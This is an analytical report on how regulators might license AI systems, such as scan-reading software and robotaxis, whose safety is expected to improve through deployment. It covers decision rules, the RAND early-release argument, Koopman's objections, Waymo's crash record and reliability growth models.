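# Licensing AI Systems Whose Safety Is Expected to Improve Through Deployment

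## What it means for a licence to count future improvement

A licence is permission that a company must get from a public authority before putting a product into use. Medicines and many medical devices have long needed one, and some AI systems now do too, including self-driving cars and software that reads medical scans. Regulators usually judge a product as it is when they decide. This practice suits AI badly because makers can keep changing a system after release and often learn what to change from its failures in use.

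Suppose a company has built software that reads emergency head scans on its own. Radiologists miss 10 serious findings in every 1,000 such scans, and the software misses 11. The company says that once hospitals are using the software, its engineers can study the misses, retrain it and bring the figure down to 6 within a year. The regulator cannot license the software on today's figures, but it might be able to if it counts the expected improvement. Patients in the first months would then run a slightly higher risk so that later patients could run a much lower one.

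The radiologists' 10 misses per 1,000 scans are the *baseline*, the harm that would occur without the system. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which harm can occur, counted here in scans and elsewhere in miles, patients or queries. The *failure rate* is the expected number of harmful failures per unit of exposure. The *release threshold* is the level of safety, or of evidence for safety, that a system must reach before anyone may use it. After release, the company learns from *field data*, which are records of how the system performs in real use, including failures, near misses and complaints. The regulator can attach *post-market obligations* to the licence, which are duties that continue after release, such as monitoring the system, reporting accidents or completing a study.

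### Locked, updated and continually learning systems

How much a system can improve after release depends first on how its maker can change it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices, described the range of possibilities in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A "locked" algorithm, at one end of the range, gives the same result every time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An algorithm at the other end keeps learning, so the same scan might produce one answer in March and a different one in June. The FDA divides this kind of change into a learning stage, in which the algorithm learns from new cases how its behaviour should change, and an updating stage, in which the new version goes into use. A company can therefore have an algorithm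 learn from hospital data for months without changing the version used on patients.

Much commercial software sits between the two ends. The maker retrains and tests a new version in-house, releases it, and leaves it unchanged until the next one is ready. The FDA's later guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reserves the term "continuous learning" for changes that software puts into effect automatically, and treats changes that a person reviews or decides on as manual. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* that the frequency and scope of change affect the risk, the evidence a regulator needs and whether oversight is feasible. Each numbered version can be tested before release and stays fixed afterwards, whereas a system that learns continuously may have changed since its last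 test.

Medicine has the longest record of licensing AI, but regulators have had very little improvement to count for most medical AI so far, because nearly all of it is locked. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers generally lock them after authorisation. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported any update with new data. China's regulator forbids learning in use altogether, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). It also requires a fresh submission whenever retraining on new data changes performance by a statistically significant amount, so even a clearly safer model would have to go back for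 review. In the European Union, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), the cost of repeating the pre-market assessment often leads makers to sell static models.

However, locking a model does not keep its failure rate constant. Hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations shift and diseases present differently, and a model that cannot adjust becomes less accurate as the images drift away from those in its training data. González and colleagues treat this as the main reason for wanting updates. Even for a product that never changes, a failure rate measured on release day is a kind of forecast of its later failure rate.

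Updating a model doesn't guarantee progress either. González and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that continues training on new cases loses the ability to handle old ones. Afdideh and colleagues deliberately produced a milder case. They repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a growing pool of patient records. The first version caught 72.3% of sepsis cases and correctly cleared 93.3% of the other patients. In a later round they contaminated the training pool with records from a different hospital. The resulting version was trained on more data but caught only 70.2% of sepsis cases, while correctly clearing 95.0% of the other patients. Whether that counts as improvement depends on how serious a missed case is relative to a false alarm. A regulator who wants to hold a company to a promise of fewer failures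 therefore has to decide in advance which failures count and how much weight each gets.

Frequent updates also carry a risk from the cumulative effect of many small modifications. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) includes this among the regulatory risks that emerged from conversations with staff at a medical device maker, a car-security expert and a policy expert who had worked for Britain's device regulator. The sample was very small, at five people, but the concern is easy to follow. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before may never notice how far the product has moved from the version that was licensed.

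### Improvement, evidence and adaptation

A company that says its system will get safer through deployment may mean that engineers will change the system, that people will find out from its record how safe it already was, or that the people around it will learn to cope with it. Each can happen without the others, and a regulator can give credit for any one alone.

The scan-reading software is an example of improvement. Suppose the company has tested the present version on so many old scans that its miss rate, 11 per 1,000, is not in doubt. If the regulator would normally allow at most 10 misses per 1,000 but accepts 11 because it expects the rate to fall to 6 next year, it has relaxed the threshold by one miss per 1,000. That relaxation is an *improvement credit*.

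Suppose a driverless van with locked software has covered 100,000 miles without an injury crash. That is the minimum distance California requires of light vehicles before commercial deployment, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Suppose also that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and that crashes occur at random at a steady rate. A van exactly as safe as a human driver would complete the 100,000 miles without an injury crash about 90% of the time, and a van ten times as dangerous would do so about 37% of the time. The clean record therefore cannot rule out that the van is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. If the regulator licenses it anyway, on the ground that a few million miles of operation will show whether it is safe, the regulator gives an *evidence credit*, meaning that it accepts weaker proof at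 release because operation will supply more. This credit does not require the van to improve, because a safe van with locked software would have been safe from its first day.

Adaptation also happens outside the software. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station does more harm if the crew doesn't know how to move it. April 2026 rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) require companies to update their plans for dealing with emergency crews every year, give those crews a voice link answered within 30 seconds, and meet new training requirements (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A regulator could tolerate some stalled cars in the first months because it expects crews to get quicker at clearing them, even if the software doesn't change and its stalling rate is known exactly.

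The two credits should be kept apart because they expose the public to different risks. With an improvement credit, the regulator knowingly accepts extra harm for a while, and that harm will continue unless the engineers improve the system, so the natural safeguard is a deadline. With an evidence credit, there may be no extra harm, or there may be a great deal that nobody has detected yet, so the regulator needs prompt reporting and the power to withdraw the licence. A company that asks for both at once makes the regulator's job harder, because each update changes the system whose record was supposed to supply the missing evidence.

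### Three decision rules

A regulator could decide the scan-reading case in at least three ways. Here r₀ is today's failure rate, r₁, r₂, … are the rates in each later period, and x₁, x₂, … are the exposures in those periods.

Under a *fixed threshold*, the regulator grants the licence only if today's failure rate is no higher than a set level T:

r₀ ≤ T

With T at the baseline of 10 misses per 1,000, the software fails at 11, whatever the company plans for next year. The regulator still has to decide how sure it must be that r₀ is below T, so an evidence credit is still possible here even though an improvement credit is not.

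A *limit on lifetime harm* applies to everything that goes wrong over the whole period of use. The regulator multiplies the failure rate by the exposure in each period, adds up the results and compares the total with a limit L:

r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ ≤ L

Suppose hospitals run 25,000 scans a quarter through the software, and its misses per 1,000 scans fall from 11 in the first quarter to 10, 8 and then 6. It misses 275 findings in the first quarter, then 250, 200 and 150, for a total of 875. Radiologists reading the same 100,000 scans would have missed 1,000. If the regulator sets L at 1,000, the software passes despite its 25 extra misses in the first quarter. But if the software never improves, it misses 1,100 findings over the year. If those are the only two possible outcomes, the regulator must put the chance of improvement at about 45% or higher for the expected total to fall below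 1,000. The rule gives the software credit for improvement that hasn't happened yet, so its result depends on how accurate the forecast is.

The third rule is *limited exposure that widens with evidence*. Here the regulator caps the amount of use in the next period according to what the record shows so far:

xₜ₊₁ ≤ C(Eₜ)

Eₜ stands for the evidence at the end of period t, and C for the cap that such evidence justifies. The cap can go down as well as up. In the example, the regulator might allow 1,000 scans in the first quarter, with a radiologist checking each one. Even without the checks, the expected number of misses would be 11, compared with 10 under ordinary care. A trial of this size would detect software that misses 40 findings per 1,000 scans. It could not show whether the software is slightly worse or slightly better than a radiologist, because chance alone will often move the count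 by three or more in either direction.

Some developers already think this way. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* (2025), a paper on heart monitoring in clinical trials, suggests that a device might "learn" in a low-risk setting and that its maker would then freeze the model until the next planned version.

Regulators can also combine the rules, as California does for driverless vehicles. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to deploy commercially. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles at each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and may restrict a fleet's size, location or speed when public safety requires it. In November 2026 it used its powers to bar Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after recent incidents. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026)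 reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard". Before allowing deployment, the DMV must also find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington points out that the regulations don't define that phrase. Because the threshold has no number, an official could grant either kind of credit without disclosing it or saying how large it was.

### Where AI needs permission before use

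As of late 2026, medical devices and driverless vehicles are the main areas in which an AI system needs a licence of this kind. In the United States, a maker of medical AI has to go through one of the FDA's routes to market, depending on the device's risk and whether a similar product is already on sale. In the European Union, the maker has to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The FDA also lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which says which updates the maker may release without a new approval and how it will test each of them. The plan makes improvement quicker and cheaper, but it doesn't give the maker an improvement credit. The FDA makes clear that its recommendations leave the ordinary standards for clearance and approval unchanged, so the first version still has to meet them without counting later improvements.

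Requirements for driverless vehicles vary by place, even within one country. California requires a permit and now reviews a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. For nearly a decade, the US federal road-safety agency has only encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, which, according to Covington, it neither approves nor comments on.

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, mostly have duties to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 lets the largest developers design their own risk management, then requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. These are mostly post-market obligations that are not tied to a licence, so a developer that expects its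 model to become safer in use can release it before then without anyone's approval. That could change if Congress takes up a Senate draft that would give the federal government the power to stop a release, as reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

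## The argument from lifetime harm

Under a limit on lifetime harm, a regulator can have good reason to license a product early, because the baseline harm continues while the product stays off the market. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made the best-known version of this argument in 2017, about self-driving cars. More than 37,000 people had died on US roads the year before. If self-driving cars will eventually prevent most such deaths, and if they get safer by driving, then keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect could cause more deaths than it prevents.

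### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a tool that estimates road deaths year by year in a future with self-driving cars and in one without them. The tool does not forecast how good the cars will be or how fast people will take them up. Users supply those assumptions themselves, along with others about how much driving will grow, how much safer ordinary cars will become, whether self-driving cars will lead people to travel more, and whether makers can upgrade cars already on the road. In simplified form, the deaths in any one year are

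D = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

where M is the number of miles that all cars drive, s is the share of those miles that self-driving cars cover, h is the death rate per mile for human drivers and a is the rate for self-driving cars. The path of s over the years is the *adoption curve*, and the path of a is the *learning curve*.

Suppose 37,000 people a year would die in crashes without self-driving cars, and total mileage stays the same. If the cars cover 10% of miles and are 10% safer than human drivers, they prevent 1% of the deaths, or 370 a year. If they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they prevent 72%, or about 26,600 a year. An early release therefore saves few lives at first, and nearly all of its value depends on how the cars' share of miles and their safety change over time.

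In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare three policies, which allow the cars on the road once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The researchers ran 500 different futures, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). Release at 10% saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all of them, in many cases by more than half a million lives. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

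RAND illustrates the result with two of these futures. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then trust them more and adoption takes 30 years instead of 40, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

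Earlier adoption, rather than learning, probably accounts for most of the additional 520,000 lives saved. With early release, the cars become nearly perfect five years sooner, in 2035 instead of 2040, but adoption starts 20 years sooner.

The cars in RAND's early-release policy are also safer than human drivers from the start. On average, each mile they drive in place of a person lowers the risk, even if the software never improves. A regulator whose threshold is the human baseline could license them without any improvement credit. The credit is needed only if the regulator would otherwise require cars to be 75% or 90% safer than human drivers. RAND's results are therefore an argument against a very strict threshold, but they don't directly support releasing a system that is less safe than what it replaces.

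A 10% margin is also small. A car that is 10% safer per mile causes more deaths overall if it leads people to drive more than about 11% further. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that the margin might not come from the automation. They imagine a self-driving car that beats the average car by 10% only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. That car could be more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person driving, and comparing it with the average car would hide this.

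Others object to treating human driving as the only alternative. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) points out that protected cycle lanes also prevent deaths. The model can account for this by letting h fall over time, and a city can build cycle lanes without banning robotaxis. But the safer human driving becomes, the less is lost by waiting. Zipper (2026) disputes the claim, common among the industry's supporters, that rules slowing robotaxis are in effect killing people.

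Kalra and Groves were more cautious than many who cite them, concluding that a requirement somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect might save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of the autonomous vehicle company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND says that neither the spouse nor the companies influenced the report.

### When the system starts out worse

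Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* sets out a bolder version of the argument. It describes self-driving as a life-saving technology that improves faster the more risk its developers take, and examines what follows if only the total number of accidents matters. It presents this as a theoretical exercise that most people would not advocate. On this view, a regulator might license a system that is more dangerous than the baseline, because deploying it would prevent more harm later than it causes now.

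Suppose the baseline is 10 harms per million uses, and a new system causes 12 per million over its first 10 million uses, 8 per million over the next 10 million and 5 per million over the 10 million after that. The table gives the number of harms under four outcomes.

| Outcome | First 10 million uses | Next 10 million | Last 10 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
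| Release, and the system improves | 120 | 80 | 50 | 250 |
| Release, and it never improves | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| Release, no improvement, withdrawal after 10 million uses | 120 | 100 | 100 | 320 |

If the system improves as planned, release prevents 50 harms. If it never improves and stays in use, release causes 60 more. With p as the probability of improvement, release breaks even when

250p + 360(1 − p) = 300

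which gives p = 60/110, or about 55%. If the regulator will withdraw the system after 10 million uses unless it has improved, the 360 becomes 320 and the break-even point falls to 20/70, or about 29%. A regulator who can be relied on to withdraw a failed product can therefore accept a much less certain promise. Delay quickly erodes the advantage. If withdrawal comes only after 20 million uses, the total is 340 and the break-even probability is 44%, and the history of conditional drug approval gives reason to expect delay.

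The gain also comes late. After 20 million uses, the improving system has caused 200 harms, as many as the baseline would have. All of the net saving comes from the last 10 million uses, so if a better product replaces the system before then, the extra early harms will have brought no net reduction. Discounting future harms matters less, because an improvement that was certain to happen would stay worthwhile unless the regulator counted each period's harms at less than about 46% of the previous period's.

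Both the RAND argument and this bolder version rest on some premises that the arithmetic takes for granted.

### Whether improvement needs release

The table compares release with no release, but a company can also improve its system in simulation and supervised trials and release it later. The case for early release therefore depends on how much more slowly the system would improve without it. Suppose trials alone would bring the rate down to 8 per million by the second 10 million uses and to 5 by the third. Waiting would then lead to 100, 80 and 50 harms, a total of 230, which is 20 fewer than the 250 from immediate release. If trials work half as fast, and the system enters use at 8 per million only for the last 10 million uses, waiting leads to 280 harms, 30 more than immediate release.

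In 2017, Kalra and Groves of RAND argued that self-driving software would improve much more slowly without widespread deployment. It learns largely from encountering new roads, weather and situations, and small fleets with trained safety drivers were covering too few miles. They found that waiting could match early release only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they judged implausible.

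Simulation has weakened that argument. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates ordinary traffic, including unscripted dangerous events, and reports a test of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open driving system. In about 6,000 episodes, the module crashed roughly once every 240 simulated miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Its developers could therefore learn that it was unfit for the road without endangering anyone. But the test gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so it could not reveal crashes caused by errors in interpreting camera images.

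Some hazards are also hard to foresee. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, tracked only its front half and drove into the back half. Other robotaxis became stranded together when a concert overloaded the mobile phone network nearby. Koopman and Widen, both critics of the industry, think that self-driving cars may face a very large number of such hazards, each so rare that developers cannot find them all before release. This is a point in favour of learning from deployment.

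Some of the early learning can happen with a safety driver, who can brake when the car misjudges a bus. Mass strandings, however, appear only when a company has many driverless cars on the road. Supervision also doesn't prevent all harm. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. Investigators found that the software expected people to cross only at official crossings, that the car's emergency braking had been switched off, that the driver was not watching the road, and that Uber's safety culture had serious deficiencies. A regulator comparing early release with longer testing therefore has to count the harm that testing causes.

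### How well anyone knows the learning curve

RAND says that it does not know the curve. On the web page for its interactive model, *Enemy of Good*, it calls the forces behind performance and adoption "deeply uncertain". It ran 500 futures to cope with this uncertainty, since a policymaker doesn't have to know which assumptions are right if one policy comes out ahead under all of them. That is a strong reply, but it covers only the futures that the researchers chose to run. A count of scenarios is also not a probability. If early release wins in 480 of the 500 futures, its chance of winning in reality could still be well below 96%, because the 20 unfavourable futures may be the likeliest.

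Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, has been the most persistent critic of giving credit for expected improvement. In a presentation to San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman (2023) listed the idea that future improvement "justifies taking chances" among the industry's overstated claims, and called for a strategy of doing no harm. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress that the technology might need another 5 years to mature, or another 25, and that policy should rest on what the cars had already demonstrated. He also warned that companies under pressure to reach the next round of funding have an incentive to put deployment milestones ahead of safety. A developer's own forecast is therefore weak evidence, since the developer gains from optimism and other road users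 suffer much of the harm if the forecast is wrong.

Koopman also told the committee that no independently vetted data showed automated driving to be safer. Waymo's crash record, described below, means this is no longer true of that company on city streets. But the wider point about forecasts still holds, because three years before that record became convincing, an expert could reasonably estimate the wait at anywhere from 5 to 25 years.

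The harm rate can also rise after deployment. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the updates that spread lessons from one crash to every car can also spread a dangerous fault to all of them on the same day. Suppose the system in the example improves from 12 harms per million uses to 8, and a bad update then raises the rate to 15 for the last 10 million uses. The system would cause 350 harms in total, 50 more than the baseline. A review after the first 10 million uses would not have caught the problem, because the system was getting safer at that stage.

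The regulator can decide without knowing the exact curve, however. In the simple example, it only needs to judge whether the chance of improvement is above 55%, or above 29% with prompt withdrawal. Reliability growth models are one way to judge this from failure data instead of from the company's confidence.

### What an early accident can do

Kalra herself warned that one crash could undo the benefits of early release. RAND quotes her as saying that a major backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt" even if the car involved was relatively safe, and that this might cause the greatest loss of life over time. A car that is 10% safer than human drivers may also be far less safe than the public would tolerate. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate self-driving cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad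 acceptance would take something closer to a hundred times.

To add this danger to the worked example, suppose the system is certain to improve if it stays in use, but there is a chance q that an early accident leads to a permanent ban after the first 10 million uses. The expected number of harms is then 250 + 70q. Early release still leads to fewer expected harms than never releasing the system unless q is above about 71%. Trials followed by a later release would lead to 280 harms, which is fewer than early release once q is above about 43%, provided that the later release would not provoke a similar reaction.

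The one severe case so far happened in October 2023, when a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, then lost track of her and dragged her underneath as it pulled over. Cruise suspended operations, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in 2024, according to press coverage cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025).

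But the rest of the industry kept going, and Waymo grew to many times its earlier size. The Cruise case suggests that an early accident can put the company responsible out of business without ending the technology, which is less bad than RAND feared. The risk of closure is still a serious objection when a licence application relies on the company's system improving through deployment, because that improvement would stop if the company closed.

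### Who bears the early risk

Even if every forecast is right, the early harms and the later benefits fall on different people. In the example, the first 10 million uses harm 20 more people than the baseline would have, and the following 20 million harm 70 fewer. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones and call the decision to accept it ethically controversial.

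Public ethics bodies have been cautious about such trades. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held in 2017 that licensing is not justifiable unless a system "promises" less harm than human driving. The word "promises" leaves some room for counting harm over a system's lifetime. A 2020 report for the European Commission was stricter, recommending that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if total risk falls. If people who use the roads this year count as a category, that recommendation rules out the system in the example.

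Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, regards the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because some of its dangers become known only when people use it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapts the principles of medical research ethics to judge when the early risks are acceptable. His conditions include that the knowledge cannot reasonably be gained another way, that those in charge contain the hazards and can stop the experiment, and that the people exposed are informed and can withdraw. He also asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body, protection for vulnerable people and compensation where harm is irreversible.

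For robotaxis, these conditions are easier to meet for passengers than for everyone else. Passengers can read about the risk and take the bus instead, but pedestrians can withdraw from the experiment only by staying off the street. Approval by a public authority therefore has to serve the purpose that individual consent serves in a medical trial, and it can do so only if the authority says openly that it is granting an improvement credit.

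The burden may also fall unevenly across a city. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls.

Compensation could answer part of this objection. Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, propose a federal fund that would pay people injured by autonomous vehicles without making them go to court. They cite the US programme for vaccine injuries as a precedent, and suggest that companies might contribute according to the miles their vehicles drive. The fund would replace only claims for damages, so investigators could still pursue a company for wider misconduct. They leave many questions open, including how to value pain and suffering and whether negligent manufacturers may take part.

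The worked example shows two problems with such a scheme. Nobody can say which 20 of the 120 people harmed in the first period would have been unharmed under the baseline, so a fair fund would have to pay all 120. A flat charge per mile would also cost a company the same whether its system causes 12 harms per million miles or 5. A charge based on the measured rate of harm would make the company pay more of the cost of the early risk it asked to take, but neither charge would make up for a death or for exposing people to risk without asking them.

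In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements that a system must meet all at once, instead of adding up harm. He asks readers to imagine that self-driving cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept that result, despite the lower total. His requirements therefore include no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group and no driving for which a person would lose their licence, as well as an overall record no worse than that of comparable human drivers.

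In 2017 Kalra asked whether to admit the cars when they drive like teenagers or wait until they drive like professionals. Koopman replies that the teenagers society allows to drive make up a small share of traffic and become safer within a few years. A whole fleet that drove like an 18-year-old could dominate a city's roads and make them more dangerous for a long time.

The best reply to Koopman is that delay also harms people. In the example, if the improvement was certain, refusing the system leads to 50 more harms than licensing it, and the people harmed by the baseline did not consent to it either. Koopman and Widen respond that someone who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty under the law if they kill a person, and that a computer driver that halves road deaths should likewise be held accountable for running a red light. This is a good reason to hold companies liable for particular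 crashes, but it is less decisive for licensing, where regulators routinely accept some statistical harm to prevent more.

On the question RAND actually studied, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Koopman writes that once a system meets all the requirements, nobody should hold it back in pursuit of perfection. He would allow a car that is only slightly safer than a comparable human driver if it passes the other tests. But he rejects releasing a car that is less safe than that driver on the promise that it will improve.

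### Waymo's record

Waymo, a robotaxi company, has the largest public record for checking these premises. According to Waymo's safety data hub, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious or fatal injury (55 fewer). They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

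Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that every operator must file with the federal road-safety agency, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. It takes the human rate from police records and mileage data for the same counties, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% are not reported to the police. The adjusted rates are 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.67 for Waymo. The adjustment matters little to the conclusion, because without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be some 74% lower.

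The company does the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that included a comparison with the newest human-driven cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than even those cars, which is strong evidence that modern braking systems don't explain the whole advantage.

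This comparison has limits. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and covers only cities that get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it misses problems such as blocking a fire engine. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths, the only outcome RAND measured.

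Waymo's crash figures show its safety advantage over human drivers more clearly than they show improvement over time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis by Kusano and colleagues of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and the company has since published several updates, including one in June (Waymo, 2026). The table shows how far Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate at each point.

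| Driverless miles, cumulative | Any injury | Airbag deployed | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | not given | not given |
| About 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| More than 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was already 80% at 7.1 million miles and has barely changed since. The reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown, but it rests on about three Waymo crashes, so one more or one fewer would change it noticeably. The totals combine every software version and the mix of cities has changed, so Waymo could have improved while taking on harder streets. Even so, this record is not evidence of rapid improvement after release.

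Most of the safety seems to have come before the cars operated without drivers. Google began testing self-driving cars with people at the wheel in 2009, and Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver 14 years later. In the meantime, the company also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers and on collision avoidance. Waymo's hub cites the RAND study to explain why regulators should not wait for perfection, but the company does not ask for credit for future improvement. It says it approves each new version only after finding no unreasonable risk.

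Waymo's record counts against Kalra and Groves's premise in the RAND study that the cars were unlikely to improve rapidly without widespread deployment. By 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the trillions that Americans drive each year, Waymo's injury-crash rate was already between the 75% and 90% thresholds that RAND had argued against waiting for. Those thresholds were for deaths on all kinds of road, so the comparison is inexact, and some of the learning must have happened during the first driverless miles. But Waymo, the only company with a convincing record, achieved it through long supervised testing and a gradual release.

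Waiting for a safer system has a large benefit at this scale. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet 10% safer than people would have prevented about 100 of them, whereas Waymo prevented 841. This record doesn't show whether a less developed version, released years sooner, would have reached the same level faster. Cruise might have provided a comparison, but General Motors closed its robotaxi service before it had driven enough miles.

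## Forecasting improvement with reliability growth models

A regulator who can quickly withdraw a failed product does not need to be very sure that it will improve. In the earlier example, a 29% chance was enough. But the regulator still needs to estimate that chance, and the company's own estimate is a poor source. The regulator can instead use reliability growth models, which are statistical models that use the record of past failures to forecast how the failure rate will fall as engineers find and fix the causes.

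### From aircraft parts to software

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane published data on complex aircraft accessories that their makers had tested, repaired and tested again. When he plotted total failures against total test time, with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. Failures became less frequent as testing continued. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence procurement, treats his work as the start of the field. In 1974 Larry Crow turned Duane's pattern into a full statistical model. The US Army's systems analysis agency popularised the model, which was still the military's standard in 2015.

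Software researchers built their own reliability growth models in the 1970s. The simplest is the Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972. In it, a program starts with a fixed number of faults, each fault adds the same amount to the failure rate, and engineers permanently remove one fault after each failure. A program with ten faults, each causing one failure per million hours, starts at ten failures per million hours and falls to five after five fixes. In the Goel-Okumoto model of 1979, failures arrive at random and their expected total levels off as the faults run out. The Littlewood-Verrall model of 1973 allows for imperfect repair, so a fix will probably lengthen the wait for the next failure but may shorten it.

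All of these models assume that failures come from faults in the design and that fixing a fault lowers the failure rate, at least on average. Under these assumptions, improvement slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find.

### The price of halving the failure rate

Duane's straight line corresponds to a simple formula. If T is the cumulative exposure, the cumulative number of failures is

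N(T) = aT^b

where a sets the scale and b is the slope of the line. When b is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate and nothing is improving. When b is below 1 the system is getting better, and when it is above 1 the system is getting worse. The current failure rate is the derivative of N:

r(T) = abT^(b−1)

With b = 0.6, the failure rate is proportional to T^(−0.4). Halving it requires exposure to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7. Over that period, the cumulative number of failures grows by a factor of 5.7^0.6, or about 2.8. The next halving requires the same multiples, so by the time the rate falls to a quarter, exposure has reached 32 times its original level and cumulative failures have reached 8 times their original number.

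*A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* (2022), by the NASA engineer Jones, gives figures that put the slope, b, between 0.4 and 0.8 in most programmes.

| b | Cumulative exposure needed to halve the rate | Cumulative failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.6 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 16 times |

Suppose a robotaxi company has had 30 injury crashes in 10 million miles of trials, b is 0.6, and human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. The average so far is 3 crashes per million miles, and the current rate is 60% of that, or 1.8. To halve the current rate to 0.9, the company has to reach 57 million miles, and its cars will have about 55 more injury crashes before then. They become as safe per mile as human drivers at about 43 million miles. But if the regulator licenses them at 10 million miles, their total crashes after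 licensing will exceed what human drivers would have had over the same distance until they reach about 98 million miles.

In this model the failure rate falls only as exposure accumulates, so a cap on exposure slows both the harm and the learning. A promise to halve the failure rate within a year is incomplete unless the company also says how much it will operate in that year. A company with a fast-growing fleet may keep the promise easily, but it will also have the 55 crashes within that year.

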